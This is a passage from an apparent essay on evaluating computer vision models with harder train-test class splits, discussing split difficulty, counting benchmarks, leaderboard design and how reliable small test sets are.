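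One control shows that the choice of classes matters more than their number. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the score by only about 0.6 points. For the bird, car and aircraft datasets, Vaze and colleagues pretrained on Places without labels because ImageNet contains some of the classes in those tests.

In *Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025), the order of models does change between splits. For each of 211 attributes, such as having four legs, a linear classifier uses a pretrained model's features to predict whether kinds of object that were not in training have the attribute. The researchers divided 1,854 kinds of object in five ways: at random; by keeping in the training set pairs that ChatGPT judged similar; by putting in the training set the objects with the closest matches in feature space; by assigning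 whole clusters of similar features to one side; and by assigning whole human-made categories to one side. Each score is how far a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds that of guessing.

| Split | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv3 | Swin-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.6 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |
| ChatGPT pairs | 42.0 | 43.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Closest matches | 40.9 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
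| Clusters | 38.6 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Human categories | 33.2 | 32.1 | 27.1 | 25.1 |

On the hardest split, CLIP overtakes SigLIP, and DINOv3 overtakes Swin-V2. The second change is more convincing, since DINOv3 goes from 3.2 points behind to 2.0 points ahead. The table gives no confidence intervals, so CLIP's 1.1-point lead over SigLIP may be noise.

The five splits are unevenly spaced in difficulty, and the first three are nearly the same level. Fircă and colleagues also measured the correlation between success on an attribute and its concentration in one category, such as mammals. It was 0.36 or 0.37 for the first three splits, 0.12 for the clusters and 0.06 for the human categories. Harder splits may also have had less training data, because the researchers aimed for 80% of the objects in training but allowed as little as 50% for some attributes, and large groups are harder to divide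 in the intended proportions.

In *Count Anything*, Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used grouped classes for counting objects in images. They point out that separating classes by name isn't enough, because a model trained on vans and sports cars has learned much of what a car looks like. They therefore put cars, vans, SUVs and similar classes into one group and kept the whole group either in training or out of it. Their table gives the average counting error for six models trained or fine-tuned on the same data.

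| Model | Classes seen in training | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Count Anything | 12.37 | 4.79 |
| CLIP-Count | 19.16 | 7.24 |
| CountGD++ | 20.64 | 5.56 |
| VLCounter | 28.68 | 10.68 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 31.96 | 5.00 |
| SAM3 | 35.74 | 7.53 |

Every model makes smaller errors on the unseen classes than on the seen ones, so the two sets can't be equally difficult. The likely reason is that Lei and colleagues took the unseen classes only from everyday scenes and aerial images. The seen classes also include cells, tissue samples and crops, where a single image can contain hundreds of objects. LocateAnything-3B rises from fifth place on the seen classes to second on the unseen ones, but this may only be because it performs poorly on crowded images. Its pretraining data may also have included the "unseen" classes. Grouping related classes before splitting them keeps them in the same set,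 but comparing the two sets also requires images with similar numbers of objects.

### Objections

Difficulty levels built from a network's features may be unfair to some of the networks under test. The order of difficulty depends partly on which network supplies the features. When Oh and colleagues ranked eight datasets from most to least similar to ImageNet, CUB came second with ResNet-101 but fifth with two vision transformers. Places came first with all nine networks they tried.

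The results of Fircă and colleagues show how hard such a bias is to detect. They built their clusters from the features of Swin-V2, and Swin-V2 lost 8.9 points between the random split and the clusters, while the other three models lost 5.0 to 5.7. The split could be biased against Swin-V2 because it is based on how similar objects are in that network's features. But Swin-V2 also lost the most on the human categories, which don't depend on any network, so it may simply be worse at generalising to unfamiliar objects. Designers can build the levels with two or three unrelated networks, or with attributes or a dictionary hierarchy, and check whether the methods keep the same order. Human-made measures also have errors, but those errors don't come from one of the models being tested.

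Extra levels also take computing time, and the amount depends heavily on the axis. Varying train-test distance requires a new backbone for every training set. Pretraining a ResNet-18 took Oh and colleagues between 2.5 and 13.6 hours on one graphics card. Four levels with six draws each would require 24 such networks per training method, or between 60 and 326 hours. That is feasible for a small network but not for a model like CLIP. Varying granularity requires no new training. Bennequin and colleagues ran all their methods on one backbone and released its trained weights so that others could do the same.

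Leaderboards need one number per method, and a benchmark that makes comparison difficult may attract few users. Bennequin and colleagues counted 21 papers from 2020 and 2021 that used Meta-Dataset, which has ten collections and variable tasks, and 92 that used the simpler tieredImageNet. But a leaderboard can rank methods by one number and still show its parts. For example, *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy on base classes, accuracy on new classes and their harmonic mean in the same table. A leaderboard with several difficulty levels could similarly show accuracy at each level beside a combined score, as long as it fixed the weights beforehand.

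Scores on new splits also can't be compared directly with published results. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning* warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the official splits, and *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* gives a similar warning about its own ten datasets. Keeping the standard split as one of the levels, as Milbich and colleagues did in their retrieval benchmark, would solve most of this problem.

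A more serious objection is that the hardest splits may not resemble any task people need. A program that swaps classes until two sets are as far apart as possible produces an extreme case, and few users will train on manufactured goods to recognise wolves. This doesn't favour the standard benchmark, because its random tasks are no more natural, as the bathtub and cabbage example showed. But it is a good reason to keep the hardest level from dominating an average, and to check that the levels predict accuracy on real collections that weren't used to build them. The evidence so far is mixed, since Arnold and Sha's distance measure predicted accuracy fairly well on tasks with birds but only weakly on tasks with aircraft or flowers.

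For someone with a particular application, the best test is on their own classes rather than a benchmark, provided they have enough labelled images. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within five points takes about 320 labelled test images, and with 50 images the margin is about 13 points. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that accuracy estimates from the support set alone were still substantially wrong with up to 20 images per class.

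A few labels can still help with narrower decisions. Shimabucoro and colleagues used cross-validation within each support set to choose one setting of a simple classifier. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.8 on miniImageNet, but fell by 0.9 on Meta-Album, where the confidence interval was wider than the change.

They also suggest combining a user's few labels with a method's results on other tasks. Difficulty levels would make this more useful, because the user could start from the results at the level closest to their own classes. In their miniImageNet results for ProtoNet, the benchmark average is off by about seven points on a typical task, and cross-validation is off by about nine. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, a weighted average of the two estimates would be off by five to six points.
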